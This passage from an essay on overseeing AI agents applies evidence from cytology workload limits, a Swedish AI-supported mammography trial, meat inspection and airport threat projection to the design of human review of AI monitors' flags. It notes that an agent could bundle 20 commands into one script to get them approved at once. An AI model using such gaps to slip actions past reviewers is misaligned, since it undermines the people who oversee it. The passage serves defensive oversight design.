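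The limit applies to the person, so a screener can't read 100 slides at one laboratory and then 100 more at another. It is a maximum rather than a target, and a supervisor must set each screener's individual limit according to measured performance and reassess it every six months. The laboratory must also have someone re-examine at least 10 percent of the slides that screeners judged normal.

The limit of 100 slides a day seems to rest more on professional judgement than on measurements of how accuracy changes with speed. Later evidence supports having a limit but suggests a lower one for newer equipment. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied screeners who used a machine that picks out the parts of each slide to examine, and reported the results in *Increasing cytotechnologist workload above 100 slides per day using the ThinPrep imaging system leads to significant reductions in screening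 accuracy* (2010). Federal rules count a slide as half if the screener looks only at those parts, so the legal limit can reach 200 a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using such machines average no more than 70.

A company could build a similar limit into its software for approving AI agents' actions. Once a reviewer had handled a set number of requests, the software would hold further requests or send them to someone else. This would protect each reviewer's time directly, unlike the limits at arXiv and STOC, which restrict how much each author submits. The company would first have to measure how many requests its reviewers can handle well, and measure again whenever the task changed. It would also have to define what counts as one request, because an agent could otherwise put 20 commands into one script and get them all approved at once.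 Someone who isn't responsible for shipping the product should control the limit, or the company will probably raise it when a deadline approaches.

### Letting a machine read first

A breast-screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, provides the strongest evidence that fewer human readings need not reduce detection. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious spots on higher-risk images.

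Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening, so they are the closest equivalent to escapes.

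| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms, as a share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The upper end of that range is just within the 20 percent increase that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable.

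The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed until at least then, and some might never have caused harm. The next screening round should help to settle this, because if AI helped doctors find cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find.

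The trial still supports using a machine to choose which examinations get a second reader. But each examination was read by at least one radiologist, whereas an AI company's staff usually read only the actions that a monitor flags. The trial therefore provides no evidence about leaving low-scoring items unread.

Poultry researchers are developing machines that could do a similar first reading. *VetInspector*, by Majewski, Fagertun and colleagues, describes a Danish camera system that examines every chicken carcass, inside and out. It can record several defects on one bird and scores every well-positioned foot for sores, whereas the manual Danish method samples 100 feet. The developers present it as a tool for the official veterinarian, not a replacement. They list two problems in validating it, the lack of a reliable set of correct answers and data in which some defects are much rarer than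 others. They don't report how accurately it detects defects, so it is too early to rely on it to reduce human inspection.

The evidence on human sorters is better. According to the National Chicken Council's *NCC Comments to FSIS Docket No. FSIS 2025 0012* (2026), the Research Triangle Institute examined carcasses at eight plants before and after company employees took over the sorting. Visible faeces and signs of blood poisoning became significantly rarer, while *Salmonella* hardly changed. But like the rest of the pilot data, these results come from plants that volunteered, and there was no control group.

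The Swedish researchers could measure what the readers missed because doctors had confirmed the cancers and later diagnoses revealed many of the misses. A company that wants its monitor to replace some human readings would similarly need to know which actions were harmful, validate the monitor against that record, and have people read the riskiest actions with particular care. Sending reviewers a well-chosen selection can protect their attention, but the company has to know what the selection leaves out.

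Repeating the trial with AI agents would be difficult because harm is so rare. The two groups of women had 775 cancers between them. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a trial with 775 harmful transcripts would need nearly eight million in total, each read by at least one person.

### Planting faults that someone should find

Airport screeners face the same problem with bombs, so many airports use threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it.

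If screeners find 160 of 200 planted threats, their sensitivity is 80 percent, give or take about six percentage points. For a screener who sees only 20 in a month, the margin is about 18 points, so a manager would need many months of results before judging one person.

Planted faults may also improve detection. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that observers missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback. Training, which took about 29 hours on average, helped the airport screeners tested by Ghylin and colleagues. The number of days they had worked had no significant effect on their detection, and ordinary screening provides little feedback on misses.

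Planted faults have to look real, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. They also have to be harmless if missed. Anthropic kept them harmless in its test of Claude Code by changing only the text on the screen. A company could do the same in everyday work, or mix invented harmful transcripts with the real ones its staff read. One planted case in every 200 would add only half a percent to the workload.

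Nobody can plant a kind of fault they haven't thought of, so the company also needs someone to re-examine a random sample of the items reviewers passed, as cytology laboratories must. Neither the reviewers being assessed nor their employers should choose the sample. Jill Mauer, the former pork inspector quoted by Kelloway, claims her plant picked clean carcasses for its bacterial tests.

FSIS could measure its own inspectors this way with little extra work. Its offline inspectors already examine 80 birds per line on every shift, but they take them just before the online inspector's post, so the results show what the sorters missed. Suppose they took half of the birds just after that post instead. In a year of 250 shifts they would examine 10,000 birds from each side. If 1 percent were faulty before the online inspector and 0.5 percent after, the inspector's sensitivity would be

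1 − 0.5 / 1 = 50%

For one line and shift, inspectors' true sensitivity could be from 30 to 64 percent. Combining 100 such sets of results would narrow the range to 48 to 52 percent, or somewhat wider if faults came in clusters. FSIS could then compare sensitivity at different line speeds.

Figures that companies and regulators already collect can't replace this kind of measurement. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 items a week, of which 50 are faulty, and catches 40 of the faulty ones. The next week, 100 of the 1,000 are faulty and the reviewer again catches 40. In both weeks the approval rate is 96 percent, the queue is empty and the reviewer records 40 violations. But sensitivity has fallen from 80 percent to 40 percent, and the number of faulty items missed has risen from 10 to 60.

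In poultry plants, recorded violations can also miss problems that inspectors see. When an online inspector finds a soiled bird, the FSIS directive counts it as a violation, and requires a record, only if the plant's own final check comes before the inspector's post. Even then, the online inspector has to wait for a turn at offline duty to write the record. Hallie Varvel, the former supervisory veterinarian quoted by Kelloway, writes that staff often see problems and "can't always stop it or write it up".

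FSIS uses violation rates to support faster pork lines. From March 2022 to February 2025, inspectors recorded general sanitation violations in 0.73 percent of checks at six faster plants and 5.86 percent at comparable traditional ones. The faster plants may have been cleaner, but these rates don't show how many diseased or soiled pigs inspectors there missed.

### How many more reviewers

If throughput doubles, a company can keep the same sensitivity by doubling the number of reviewers, so that each has as much time per item as before. The rules for traditional meat inspection, as published by FindLaw, similarly set the number of inspectors by the number of carcasses per hour. But at the same sensitivity, reviewers still miss twice as many faulty items, because twice as many arrive.

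Keeping the number of escapes constant takes more people. In the escape formula, throughput × prevalence × (1 − sampling rate × sensitivity), the last factor has to halve when throughput doubles. If reviewers read every item once and find 80 percent of the faults, they have to find 90 percent after throughput doubles. They could do this if a second person also read some of the items.

If each reviewer catches 80 percent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 4 percent of the faults in items they both read, so a second reading raises sensitivity from 80 to 96 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, the company needs a second reading of 62.5 percent of items, chosen at random. That averages 1.625 readings per item, so with twice as many items the company needs 3.25 times as many reviewers.

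Reviewers often miss the same faults, however. The table uses the formula for correlated misses given earlier for two monitors.

| Correlation between misses | Faults missed by both reviewers | Items that need a second reading | Reviewers needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 63% | 3.25 times |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 89% | 3.8 times |
| 0.5 | 12% | not achievable | not achievable |

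If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, reading everything twice finds only 88 percent of problems. The company would do better to pair reviewers who notice different things, such as a security specialist and someone who knows the code.

Double reading can also make each reviewer less careful, because both know that someone else is checking. If each reviewer's sensitivity fell from 80 percent to 55, the pair would find 1 − 0.45² = about 80 percent of the faults, no more than one careful reviewer. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automated system had failed to report. People who review AI agents after an automated monitor may make the same mistake.

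A company can reduce this risk by not telling reviewers whether they are the first or second to read an item, and by planting faulty items marked as approved by an invented first reviewer.

Rotating reviewers helps against fatigue but doesn't add capacity. FSIS has its poultry inspectors divide their time equally between online and offline work. In Mackworth's experiments, volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the usual decline in detection. For people who read AI transcripts, a change of task might work as well as a rest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

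Mark Lauritsen of the food workers' union told Kelloway that most American meat plants lack the space to add workers to the line. If he is right, those plants can't hire to keep the number of pieces per worker steady, as the faster plants did. In its middle estimate, FSIS assumes that chicken plants that speed up will add one sorter per line per shift, but the online inspector still works alone.

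### What the extra care costs

Slower lines have costs for plants and perhaps for shoppers. FSIS estimates that faster chicken lines would save the industry about $386 million a year and cost it $202 million, nearly all in wages. In its model, chicken prices fall by 7 percent, but the agency asks how a 5.8 percent gain in efficiency could lower prices by more than that. The National Chicken Council also expects more jobs, steadier income for farmers and stronger exports, while the Meat Institute expects more investment in plants. Lauritsen instead predicts shorter hours and the closure of older plants.

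The National Chicken Council also disputes that there is a trade-off with safety. It points out that *Salmonella* turned up in 4.7 percent of samples from plants with waivers and 9.8 percent from other plants between January 2023 and June 2025. But plants needed good *Salmonella* results to get a waiver, which could explain the gap.

Some safeguards would cost only a small part of the savings. FSIS considered keeping the *Salmonella* requirement for faster plants. In its middle estimate, this would exclude five of the 58 plants expected to speed up, cutting the net benefit from $184 million a year to $166 million. The agency rejected the idea as unnecessarily restrictive.

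Adding a second online inspector to each line would cost about $18 million a year, or at most 0.6 cents per bird, if an inspector cost the same as a sorter. FSIS puts the full cost of a sorter at $82,080 a year, and its staffing figures imply 225 combinations of line and shift at the 58 plants. A federal inspector may well cost more, but even at double the price the plants would keep most of the gain. Nobody has measured what one inspector misses, so it is unknown whether a second would catch enough to justify the cost.

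Double reading also produces more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 2 percent of sound items, and either can reject an item alone, together they wrongly reject nearly 4 percent. Discussing disagreements reduces the false alarms but takes more time.

For AI agents, the main drawback of extra review is often delay, which can itself do harm. Suppose an agent writes fixes for security flaws, and a second review of each fix takes half an hour of work. If that review catches a serious mistake in one fix out of 500, and each mistake would take 1,000 hours to repair, it saves an average of two hours per fix. After subtracting the half hour of reviewing, the second review is worthwhile unless the delay does damage equivalent to more than an hour and a half of work. When attackers are already using a flaw, a day's delay could easily do more damage than that, so the company should release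 the fix after one review and do the second afterwards.
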